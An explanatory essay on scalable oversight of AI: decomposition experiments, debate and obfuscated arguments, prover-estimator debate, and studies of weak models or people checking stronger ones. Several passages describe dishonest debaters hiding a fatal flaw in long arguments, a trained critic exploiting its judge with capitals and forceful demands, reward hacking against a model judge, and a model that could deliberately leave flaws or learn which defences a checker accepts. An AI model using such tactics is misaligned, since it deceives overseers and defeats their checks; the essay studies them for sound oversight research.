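The individual mistakes are more informative than the percentages. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The reviewer was describing immature people in their twenties, but the quotations called them "rich kids" and "brats", which was consistent with the false claim. A reader of the full review could work out their age from scattered details, such as a mention that one of them had graduated from college, but the second expert had no short quotation that would make this clear. In another review, a whole paragraph conveyed that a film was good, although no single sentence did.

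In both cases, the meaning was spread over the text, so the pieces didn't contain it. Ought expected larger trees to help with such nuances but had not yet tried them. Judges also struggled to notice missing evidence, which contributed to eight of the nine wrongly accepted claims that Ought examined. The judges were people assessing arguments about a one-page film review, and the experts who wrote the arguments had read all of it. The experiment therefore didn't test whether the judges could have split the question well themselves.

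### Are companies evidence against splitting?

In 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued, in a deliberately one-sided polemic, that the relay's failure had been predictable. He thought anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people has seen how badly people split up intellectual work. For example, a business owner may know what a contract should achieve and a lawyer may know how to write one, but Wentworth expects an owner who is also an expert in contract law to write a better contract than the two would together. People have had good financial reasons for centuries to close this gap, and he sees no general solution.

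Wentworth accepts that some things, such as assembly lines, split well. But he objects that aligning AI by decomposition requires every important subproblem to split, so a single exception could ruin the strategy. An engineer who shared his doubts described design teams in which ten people constantly had to explain things to one another. Sometimes the best fix for a problem with a laser was to change the algorithm, which nobody would see if each person knew only about lasers or only about algorithms.

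Amplification needs a group to succeed when none of its members does more than a small, simple piece. Companies do things no individual could, but Wentworth argued that a hundred people naturally get more done in a month than one person, because they have a hundred times as much labour.

His critics argued more convincingly that copies of a model differ from employees. Copies don't have rival careers, and once developers have worked out an elaborate procedure for dividing up work, every copy can use it with no extra effort, whereas a company has to train each employee separately. Wentworth accepted the point about procedures, but said that they should then be central to the proposals and that somebody should test them on people. He was less persuaded by the point about careers, because even well-meaning workers pass on the answers they find most convincing. In a very large tree, they could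 pass on a persuasive mistake instead of a dull but correct answer at one level after another.

Before anyone had played, one of these critics had also predicted that relays would do badly. He guessed that ten-minute turns would make one hard puzzle more than 50 times slower than working alone, though he would have been much more optimistic about half-hour turns. Since people on both sides expected the relay to fail, its failure is weak evidence for either side. Wentworth's examples are a good reason to doubt that every hard question can be split into easier ones, but they can't show which questions can be split for models that follow a procedure more consistently than people do.

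### A million steps without an error

Decomposition has since had its most impressive success with language models, on a much narrower kind of task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves. When earlier researchers asked models to write out the whole solution, the models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves), but with more disks their success rate fell to zero.

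Meyerson and colleagues used a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, and made a separate call to the model for every move. Each call received the current position, the previous move and a simple rule. The rule was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move hadn't involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that left it in place. The model replied with a move and the resulting position, which went into the next call. The researchers used gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small OpenAI model that gets roughly one step in a thousand wrong, which would mean about a thousand errors over the whole puzzle. To prevent these, the system repeated each step until one answer was three votes ahead, and it finished the puzzle without a mistake.

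Splitting the task into small pieces helped because an error in one piece didn't spoil the others. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it gets m steps in a row right with probability pᵐ. At p = 0.99, a call that has to take 1,000 steps is completely correct about once in 23,000 attempts, so the votes would almost never include a correct answer. A call that takes one step is right 99 times in 100. The team calculated that the cost of a reliable solution rises exponentially with the number of steps per call, but that with one step per call it rises only slightly faster than the length of the task.

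The model's error rate per step also stayed about the same as the number of disks grew. This is what a clean split should produce, since adding disks only added more of the same easy steps.

Even here, a few steps were unexpectedly difficult. On step 10,241, the model kept mistaking the bottom disk of a stack for the top one, and it took 18 votes to settle on the right move. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long puzzles and algorithms, also finds that models cannot stay reliable over many steps unless the task is split up. But if a model consistently gets a particular step wrong, majority voting doesn't correct the error, and the whole run fails. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in theory for a model that follows a plan made up of familiar kinds of step. Simpler steps can make the error shrink faster, but the hardest step limits how fast it shrinks, and every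 step adds some error. Splitting a question therefore doesn't help much if one of the pieces still contains the whole difficulty.

### Who finds the split

In the Hanoi experiment, Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the rule and the size of a step. They note that models usually suggest the same rule if nobody gives them one, but they deliberately tested only execution, which means carrying out a plan, and not insight, which means coming up with it. Towers of Hanoi is also a famous puzzle with a published solution. The 2018 amplification experiments used hand-written rules, so they did not test insight either.

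In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had gpt-4.1-mini work out for itself how to split up the multiplication of two five-digit or two six-digit numbers, which language models often get wrong when they answer in one go. In some calls, the model proposed ways to break a problem into two simpler ones and a rule for combining the results. In other calls, it voted on the proposals. The system split each simpler problem the same way, down to a fixed depth, then solved the smallest ones and combined the answers. With enough votes, it solved all the five-digit problems and about 95% of the six-digit ones, well above the success rate of a single call.

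Here the model supplied the split itself, a condition the Hanoi experiment did not meet. But this is only modest evidence about hard questions, because schools teach children how to break up a multiplication, and a language model has probably read thousands of explanations of it. Deciding to multiply two numbers digit by digit also requires no new understanding of those numbers.

Models also split up more open-ended work, with less reliable results. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026), which diagnoses failures in AI agents, describes agents that understand the overall goal but divide it into steps that are wrong, incomplete or in a bad order. For example, an agent may leave out something a later step depends on, and it can be too late to recover by the time the mistake matters. Each step can look sensible, so checking the steps one at a time may not reveal that one is missing, just as Ought's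 judges had trouble with missing evidence.

Designers of practical systems tend to respond by making the pieces less self-contained. *OneDayAgent* (2026) describes a system for long everyday requests in which a planner writes an ordered list of subtasks. The system keeps the original request as the goal of every subtask and gives later subtasks a summary of what has happened so far. This is a sensible way to keep an agent on task, but it moves away from the idea that helpers can work without knowing the question. If a helper has to understand the request to do its part, the request can't be much harder than what the helper can understand.

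Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems have no workable decomposition, or have one that would take too much computation to find. The second possibility is almost as bad for recursive oversight as the first, because a strong model may reach a correct conclusion through steps that weaker models could follow but have no way of discovering.

An overseer could get around this by asking the strong model to split the question. Ought's experiment worked this way, with experts laying out the argument and judges checking the pieces. The helpers no longer need the insight to find a split themselves, but they have to trust that the strong model has chosen an honest one. The model could produce an obfuscated argument, meaning a long one with a flaw that neither the overseer nor an honest opponent can locate.

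## Flaws that hide in long arguments

Researchers ran into obfuscated arguments while testing debate. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this training method, in which two AI models play a zero-sum game. They take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one model, the author, has written a large change to a program and another, the critic, looks for faults. The critic claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The author traces through the function to show that it doesn't. The critic then disputes one step of the trace, which relies on a library of existing code, and the author cites the library's documentation.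 The critic replies that the program runs on a different version of the library. The judge can now settle the dispute by looking up a version number, without reading the program.

Debate is closely related to amplification. The researcher Beth Barnes explained in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) that amplification gives every subtask to a helper, whereas in debate two models each propose an answer and criticise the other's. The judge therefore sees only one path through the tree of subquestions. That path has only five splits in the five-level tree that takes 1,365 calls to run in full. But examining a single path is useful only if it leads to the mistake, and the judge relies on the honest debater to steer the debate there.

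### The physics debates

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates about physics problems in which people played all the roles. The researchers chose judges who reasoned well but had got at least one easy physics question wrong. Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the researchers countered most of them. For instance, when debaters used ambiguous words and later picked whichever meaning suited them, the researchers brought in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate and asked what the words meant.

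They had no way to counter one tactic. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was false, but neither knew which step was wrong.

To defend a false answer, a debater picks a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends both statements in the same way.

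Barnes and Christiano also give a version in formal logic. Let F be the false answer and A any claim with a 50% chance of being true. The debater asserts A, and also A ⇒ F ("if A, then F"), which is false only when A is true and F is false. Since F is false, exactly one of these two assertions is false, and nobody can say which without knowing whether A is true. The debater next picks two more even-chance claims, B and C, and replaces the two assertions with four:

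| Is A true? | Is the other claim true? | The one false assertion |
|---|---|---|
| No | B is true | B ⇒ A |
| No | B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| Yes | C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| Yes | C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

Each of the four assertions has a one-in-four chance of being the false one. After seven rounds of splitting, there are 128 assertions, and still only one of them is false.

Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct arguments like this for every physics question they had studied. They had not systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws, so the debates show that the tactic can defeat a capable opponent, but not how often it would.

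### One false step in a hundred

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of which is false, and the judge has time to inspect only one step. If the honest debater knows where the flaw is, one inspection is enough. If nobody knows, the judge has to pick a step at random and has a 1% chance of finding the flaw. Halving the argument repeatedly doesn't help, because the honest debater has to guess which half to dispute at each of about seven splits. To have a 95% chance of finding the flaw, the judge would have to inspect 95 steps.

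The same arithmetic applies to ordinary checking. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) consider an organiser who randomly checks one of the J requirements a conference schedule must meet. If the schedule has a conflict, the organiser is guaranteed only a 1/J chance of finding it.

Developers could try to make up for rare detection with heavy penalties. If the penalty for a caught lie were more than 99 times the reward for an uncaught one, lying would have a negative average reward. But training would then need about 100 debates to catch a single lie, and over 1,000 for the five-level tree, which has 1,024 questions at the bottom. This quickly becomes impractical for larger trees.

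### Why it isn't enough to know that a flaw exists

The honest debater could tell the judge that some step must be wrong because the conclusion is false. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a very large number that is not prime. The honest debater runs a fast test showing that the number has smaller factors, and gives a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks some value X and claims that there are no factors below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but to say which, the honest debater would need to know roughly where a factor lies, and finding factors is much harder than testing whether they exist. The dishonest debater also claims that the proof of the test has a mistake somewhere. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who trusts it, and another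 who says it contains an error they can't locate. Inspecting a step is unlikely to help the judge tell the two arguments apart, because even in the dishonest one that step will almost certainly be correct.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work in a real debate, because the honest debater could probably persuade the judge that the proof is simple enough for somebody to have found any mistake. They saw no such telltale difference in the physics arguments. An expert might sense that an argument's approach to a problem is suspiciously messy, but that sense comes from having solved many problems and is hard to justify to a layperson.

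A judge that rejected every long argument that fails if any step is wrong, to avoid being misled, would also reject many honest ones. Two honest physics arguments already had around 20 to 30 claims each while still far from complete, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to side with the honest debater.

This matters for latent knowledge because Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could draw out anything a model knows if people could understand each step of some argument for it, even an argument far too long for anyone to read. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough to be right unless it has many flaws. They also pointed out that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something without being able to write out an argument a layperson could check.

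### The same problem without an opponent

An amplified overseer can end up with an obfuscated argument even though no debater is trying to fool it. The strong model might supply one when asked to split a question, or H, the person in charge, might choose a bad split by accident. Barnes and Christiano describe the equivalent in amplification as a split that contains questions the model doesn't know how to answer.

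Suppose H splits "Is this bridge design safe?" into 100 claims, one of which is false. The helpers can't tell which, so they report 99% confidence in each. If H treats the claims as independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. H would get the same figure for a sound argument if the helpers were 99% sure of each step. H can't always tell the flawed argument from the sound one without expanding the entire tree of claims, and that tree no longer exists after distillation.

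### Writing out the whole argument

One reply is to make the debaters write everything down. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) worked out the theory. Earlier proofs about debate gave both debaters unlimited computing power, so the honest one could always find the flaw. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computation, even against a dishonest opponent with no limit, and the judge needs far less than either.

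In the simplest version, debater A writes out every step of the argument, debater B challenges one step, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is. In the 100-step example, B can find the false step by checking them one at a time, because each is simple enough for B to predict how a person would judge it.

People don't always agree, so the paper also has a version that uses probabilities. Suppose A is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and excludes one for a clear methodological flaw. A must state how likely a person is to agree, say 75%. If B disputes this, human raters look at the study, and A wins if roughly three-quarters of them agree. Small errors in these probabilities could add up, so the guarantee depends on a number K, where shifting the probability of each judgment by at most ε may shift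 the probability of the final answer by at most Kε. The judge then needs on the order of K² human judgments, which meaningfully reduces the work only when K² is much smaller than the number of steps.

The main limitation is that the honest side must be able to produce the complete argument in a form people could check. A model may reach a conclusion through short reasoning that people can't follow, and according to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the version people could check can be too long for the model to write out. Similarly, a radiologist might reach a diagnosis from a glance at an X-ray but be unable to write out the full argument for it.

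The judge's time doesn't seem to be the bottleneck. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved that a judge needs to read only about 23 bits for a computation built from a million elementary operations. But their proof assumes all-powerful debaters, who can always find the error, so it doesn't help with obfuscated arguments.

### Prover-estimator debate

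The 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues takes a different approach, in which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One model, Alice, is the prover. The other, Bob, is the estimator, and only has to give probabilities. A debate goes like this:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability, p, that the correct answer is yes. Alice receives a small initial reward if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's estimate.
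2. Alice says whether p is too low, too high or about right. She also splits the question into a few subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A random draw from Bob's new probabilities decides which subclaims count as true for now, and these imply an answer to the question, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. If Alice said that p was too low, she receives this answer minus p. If she said it was too high, she receives p minus the answer. Whatever she gains, Bob loses.
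5. Alice picks one subclaim to examine. Bob's probability for it becomes the new p, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. At the bottom, a human judgment replaces the random draw.

The stakes grow every round, so if Bob lies early, he loses more when the lie is exposed than he gained from it.

For the argument with one false step in 100, suppose for simplicity that all the steps appear at the same level. Bob says that the conclusion is certainly false and that exactly one step is false, with each equally likely to be it. That gives each step a 99% probability of being true. His estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing in step 4. If she picks a step at random and says that 99% is too low, she wins 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, for an average of zero. She could profit only if she knew something about the flaw's location that Bob's estimates don't reflect.

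Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that this works much more generally. For any strategy Alice uses, some Bob can use only moderately more computation than she does to produce estimates that she can't, on average, tell from the truth. A dishonest Alice therefore gets almost no reward for false answers, even when her arguments are obfuscated.

This guarantee applies only if Bob can use Alice's own abilities at every step of his computation, so it doesn't cover a Bob who is simply a weaker model. The computation he needs also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per split, so a 100-step argument would have to be spread over several levels. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but doesn't give a practical way to find him, because it constructs him by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the true answers, which nobody has for the questions that matter.

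### Arguments that can survive some mistakes

An honest Alice has a guarantee too, but only if she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable. To define stability, suppose each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. A split is ρ-stable if the conclusion then changes with probability at most ρε, however the errors are arranged.

Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, and the question is whether most studies support it. Ten of the 40 would have to be wrong to produce a tie, so ρ is 4. If each study has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 4% chance of disappearing. In a chain of 100 steps that must all be true, ρ is 100. A 1% chance of error in each step can then make the conclusion certain to be false, as it was in Bob's estimates.

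Without stability, Bob can use those estimates against an honest Alice. Suppose all 100 steps are true and Alice knows it, but Bob says the conclusion is false and gives each step a 99% chance of being true. Alice can challenge his estimate for any step as too low, but she wins only 0.01. If the rules are set for ρ = 4 and there is one level of splitting, an honest Bob would have lost 1/16 to her, so he does better by lying. Setting the rules for ρ = 100 removes this incentive, but it also cuts Alice's guaranteed reward to 1/10,000. Training would then need on the order of 100 debates to get a useful signal, about as many as with random inspection.

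Instability may prevent Alice from winning with a correct argument, but it doesn't help her win with a false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think that empirical science and legal arguments will often be stable, since they tend to combine many uncertain pieces of evidence. They suggest having a computer check mathematical proofs separately, because those usually aren't stable. An earlier version of their paper defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main theorem. A July 2026 revision corrected it.

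The method probably wouldn't make the honest physics arguments succeed, since a mistake in any one of their many claims could defeat them too. This seriously limits an overseer's ability to learn what a model knows, because the model may know the answer and every step leading to it but still have no stable way to argue for it.

A similar condition applies when there is only one model and no debate. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that a judge can efficiently check a model's long computation if changing a small fraction of the human judgments in it would not change the result. For example, if an argument can go wrong only when at least 20 of its 100 steps are false, checking ten steps at random would expose a bad argument about 90% of the time. The paper also cites a proof that no such method works for every computation, because when the result depends on every judgment,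 the judge may have to check them all.

### Attempts to train debaters

The first attempt to train models on the full prover-estimator game failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) had two copies of a very small Llama model (one billion parameters) debate reading-comprehension questions about long passages. Instead of learning to argue truthfully, the models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative behaviour. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between what the game rewards in theory and what models can learn in training.

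That is a real concern, since the theorem doesn't provide a way to find a good Bob. But the result is weak evidence about what larger models could learn from the game. A model this small may be unable to play either role well, and Guan and Hou departed significantly from the theory by training the estimator to give accurate probabilities rather than to beat the prover.

A simpler form of debate has done better. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Brown-Cohen and Kenton at Google DeepMind, describes a setup in which Alice solves competition mathematics problems, Bob criticises her solutions and a language model judges the solutions. When Alice was trained without Bob, the judge's scores kept rising while her true accuracy peaked and then fell. With Bob, her accuracy rose higher and then levelled off. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts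 alone and training on the correct answers.

This is good evidence that an opponent can make a reward harder to exploit, but it isn't much of a test of obfuscated arguments, because the judge saw each debate in full. Bob also learned to exploit the judge. He wrote in capital letters and demanded that the judge reject Alice's "catastrophic" errors, and in preliminary runs her accuracy collapsed unless the researchers limited the length of his visible criticism. They acknowledge that this limit might also stop him from explaining a subtle flaw. Even a well-designed debate needs a judge who can tell a good criticism from a forceful one. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate helped only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

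## Whether weak models can check what they could not produce

Debate, like every other form of recursive oversight, needs a judge who can recognise good work without being able to do it. The second premise is that weak models can be such judges. This depends on whether an answer can take much more ability or effort to find than to verify.

Checking a result can take far less work than producing it, as multiplying matrices (tables of numbers) shows. Suppose a model multiplies two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, A and B, and reports the result, C. Redoing this in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. Zhang and colleagues point to a faster test, Freivalds' check, which doesn't require trusting the model or knowing how it found C. The checker picks a random column of zeros and ones, multiplies it by B and then by A, and compares the outcome with C times the same column. This takes about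 three million multiplications, and if C is wrong anywhere, the two outcomes differ at least half the time. If the checker repeats the test ten times with new random columns, a wrong C has at most a one-in-1,024 chance of passing every time.

Few tasks have a test this good, so a measure that also covers worse tests is useful. Let t be the share of right answers a checker accepts, and f the share of wrong answers it accepts. By Bayes' rule, an acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f. Passing ten rounds of Freivalds' check multiplies the odds by at least 1,024. If a checker accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, the ratio is 1 and its approval leaves the odds unchanged, however careful the checker seems.

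### Proof checkers

The gap between checking and producing is probably widest in formal mathematics. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or model writes out a proof in a precise language, and a fairly small program checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The program could not find a difficult proof itself, but it would catch a single false step among a million. The judges of the physics debates could miss a false step because they could inspect only a small part of each argument.

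Suppose a strong model proves a famous conjecture in Lean, using a construction that no mathematician has thought of. Experts might need months to understand the construction, but Lean can check the proof without the ingenuity needed to find it.

Lean certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement. Zhang and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that the formal statement faithfully represents the original claim. For example, Lean's natural numbers start at zero, so a theorem about "every natural number below zero" is true no matter what it asserts. A model could pass the check by proving such a theorem, but the proof would be uninformative.

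Somebody therefore has to read the definitions. This is manageable for a famous conjecture, since the definitions are much shorter than the proof and many experts know what they should be. It would be harder for a claim like "this program never leaks private data", because the definition of a leak might omit the one way the program leaks. Most questions people would like to ask a strong model, including whether the diamond is still in the SmartVault, have no formal version to check.

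### Weak models that question stronger ones

Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations on questions with no exact test. One model answered a multiple-choice question and gave supporting claims. A second model could accept the answer, reject it or challenge the weakest part of the argument. An answer counts as accepted in the table only if the first model never changed it. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and the 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam are harder.

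| Questions | Answering model | Checking model | Right answers accepted (t) | Wrong answers accepted (f) | t/f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 15% | 4.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 54% | 4% | 12.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | 25% | 32% | 0.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 37% | 2.0 |

On GPQA, the answers Haiku accepted were right 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the rest. On the harder exam, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, although the difference could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only the ones it partly understood.

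The exam is an imperfect test of the premise because Sonnet's first answer was right only 19% of the time, so Haiku was mostly checking a model that couldn't answer the questions either. The last pair did better, but both of its models are different, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the checker.

Zhang and colleagues then gave Sonnet the correct answers to the GPQA questions and told it to defend wrong ones. Haiku accepted 6% of these defences. When they also told Sonnet that its checker was a smaller model and to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 9%, though the difference could again be chance. These are fairly good results for a weak checker. But Sonnet was following instructions, whereas a model in training would be rewarded whenever a defence worked, so it could gradually learn which defences Haiku accepts.

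### A baseline that is hard to beat

In an earlier study, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues had weak language models judge stronger ones on a wider range of tasks. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, and with direct answering, in which the judge gets no help. When the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task. Debate also beat direct answering when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. On other tasks, the results were mixed.

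The text seems to matter because it gives the debater an advantage over the judge that has little to do with intelligence. A debater can search a long story for the decisive sentence, and a judge can understand that sentence without having read the story. If the answer depends on a difficult piece of reasoning, the debater may have nothing so simple to quote.

A consultant that is wrong half the time is also a weak baseline, because a judge that always trusts it will be right only half the time. Real models are usually right about the questions people ask them, so Kenton and colleagues also tested open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend.

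Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested open consultancy on people in *Confirmation Bias*. They recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants saw an answer from GPT-4 and were told that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of the participants also got six questions, written by GPT-4, meant to help them check its answer.

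GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants with the extra guidance were right on 73%, and those without it on 74%. On average, they would have done at least as well by accepting every GPT-4 answer without any research.

A little arithmetic shows why this baseline is so hard to beat. Suppose a model is right with probability p, and a judge who rejects its answer switches to the other one. The judge gains on the wrong answers they reject and loses on the right ones, so they beat simple acceptance only if

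(1 − p)(1 − f) > p(1 − t)

The judge has to reject wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which it rejects right ones when p = 0.75, and at more than 99 times that rate when p = 0.99. A checker that improves decisions when the model is mediocre can therefore make them worse when the model gets better, even if the checker is as good as before.

The participants were no more accurate than if they had simply trusted GPT-4, but their judgments still had some value as a training signal. An overseer who accepts every answer teaches the model nothing, because all answers earn the same reward. If the overseer accepts right answers somewhat more often than wrong ones, the rewards favour the truth on average, at least until the model learns to predict the overseer's mistakes. The participants did distinguish right answers from wrong ones to some extent, since they moved less towards GPT-4's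 answer when it was wrong.

### When finding nothing counts as evidence

More worryingly, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Many reasoned that they had found nothing to contradict it. One participant wrote that "the only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct".

Failing to find a mistake is good evidence that an answer is right only if the search would probably have exposed a mistake. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and research never seems to contradict a right answer. If research exposes nine in ten wrong answers, a search that finds nothing should raise the 75% to about 97%. If it exposes only one in ten, the figure should rise to 77%. The participants had no way of telling which kind of search they had done. Experts later reviewed the guidance for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong,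 and judged that only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people talked to a language model about difficult questions. The model alone was right 75% of the time. The half of the people who first read its arguments for both possible answers scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model. The other half scored 69%, which was significantly worse. According to the longer version of the study, *Confirmation bias* (2025), seeing both arguments made people more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong.

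These findings cast doubt on a more optimistic result from 2022, when Bowman and colleagues found that people talking to a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on factual questions, people who ended up with the right answer had sent fewer messages (4.5 on average, against 5.6), and that those who sent none did best. This suggests that people answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. That strategy can beat both the person and the model without anyone checking the model's answers, but it can't beat the model alone once the model knows everything the person knows.

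The pattern also has a more innocent explanation, since people probably send more messages about harder questions. And it didn't appear in a second task, about long stories that participants had no time to read. Those participants knew too little to answer by themselves, so some of the improvement may have come from real checking.

None of the participants in these studies were experts, and the help they got was simple. Recchia and colleagues stress that their results provide little evidence about stronger methods, such as debates with several rounds.

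### Criticising instead of grading

A weak model might be able to help without deciding whether an answer is right. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a strong model answer a question, a weak model criticise the answer, and the strong model revise it. The criticism could be as general as a suggestion to check for a missing condition. The critic didn't have to know the solution, because the strong model might find it after checking what the critic suggested.

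The strong model was Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, and the critic was a version with 3.8 billion. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, accuracy with one attempt rose from 62% to 72%. On GPQA Diamond, it rose from 50.5% to 52%, or about three questions. The gains on GPQA were larger when the strong model had 16 attempts and Jin and colleagues counted a question as solved if any of them succeeded. They also tried giving all 16 attempts the same critique, which they chose in different ways:

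| Critique given to the strong model | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no revision | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| One that had turned a right answer into a wrong one | 83.3% | 88.0% |
| One chosen at random | 87.4% | 88.5% |
| A new one for each attempt | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| One that had turned a wrong answer into a right one | 92.4% | 90.9% |

On IFEval, even the harmful critiques beat no critique by ten percentage points, so most of the gain may have come from the chance to revise rather than from the content of the critiques. The experiment didn't test a strong model revising its answers without a critique, which would have settled this. The critic's advice clearly mattered more on GPQA. But each GPQA question has only four options, and the score counts any success in 16 attempts, so a critique can raise the score just by making the model change its answer.

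Jin and colleagues also trained strong models to give, without a critique, the answers they would give after reading a good one. On IFEval, average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 science questions, a different, smaller model improved from 38.2% to 42.7% about halfway through training but fell back to 39.3% by the end.

This training used a critique only if the revised answer was correct, so even with the weak critic, someone had to know the correct answer. An overseer lacks that knowledge on the hardest questions. The strong model also decides how to revise its answer after a critique. This is useful if the model has overlooked something it knows, but a model that put in a flaw deliberately can leave it there.

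### Criticising the critics

If a critique is too hard to judge, another critic can criticise it. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) proposes that criticising a critique is easier than criticising the original work, and that each further level of critique may be easier still.

Suppose a model writes a 60-page assessment concluding that a drug works. A critic objects that the trial is unreliable because too many patients dropped out of the group that received the drug. A second critic replies that just as many dropped out of the other group. The overseer now only has to compare two dropout counts, instead of judging 60 pages of medicine and statistics. Each level can make the task easier because a critique usually concerns one part of the work, and a reply one part of the critique.

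Some disputes don't become easier to judge in this way. If the first critic objects that the statistical method is wrong for this kind of data, and the second replies that it is standard, the overseer needs nearly as much statistics to judge the reply as to judge the assessment. Later critics, however good, also never consider a flaw that the first one misses.

The 2025 paper tested the idea with both people and models as critics and reported encouraging results. The questions had known answers, so the researchers could tell whether the higher-level judgments were better. The results are some evidence that the difficulty can fall from one level to the next, but they don't show that it would keep falling if a strong model chose its arguments to be hard to judge.

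### Judging research

A plan for research that nobody has done yet may be almost as hard to check as to produce. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) call judging such plans a bottleneck for AI research agents, which could put a lot of effort into flawed methods if they judge badly.

*TASTE*, an August 2026 benchmark by Baig, Joren and Benton, tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident about both scores and the scores differed by at least two points. For each pair, a model has to pick the proposal the researcher preferred.

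The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred choice 60% of the time, narrowly better than chance. No other model, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 5, was clearly better than guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time.

Some of the models' failures had little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by as much as 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although their instructions warned against this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

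But people found the task difficult too. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement reached 68%, but only for judgments in which the researcher was strongly confident. Some disagreements came from misreadings, which a conversation could fix. Others came from different expectations about how well a technique would work, or different views on how much novelty and importance should count.

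The 77% therefore applies to the clearest cases, and it measures agreement with the researchers rather than correctness. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* doubted that the judges had enough resources to give a considered opinion. Nobody knows which proposals would have led to good research, so a model that disagrees with the researchers could occasionally be right.

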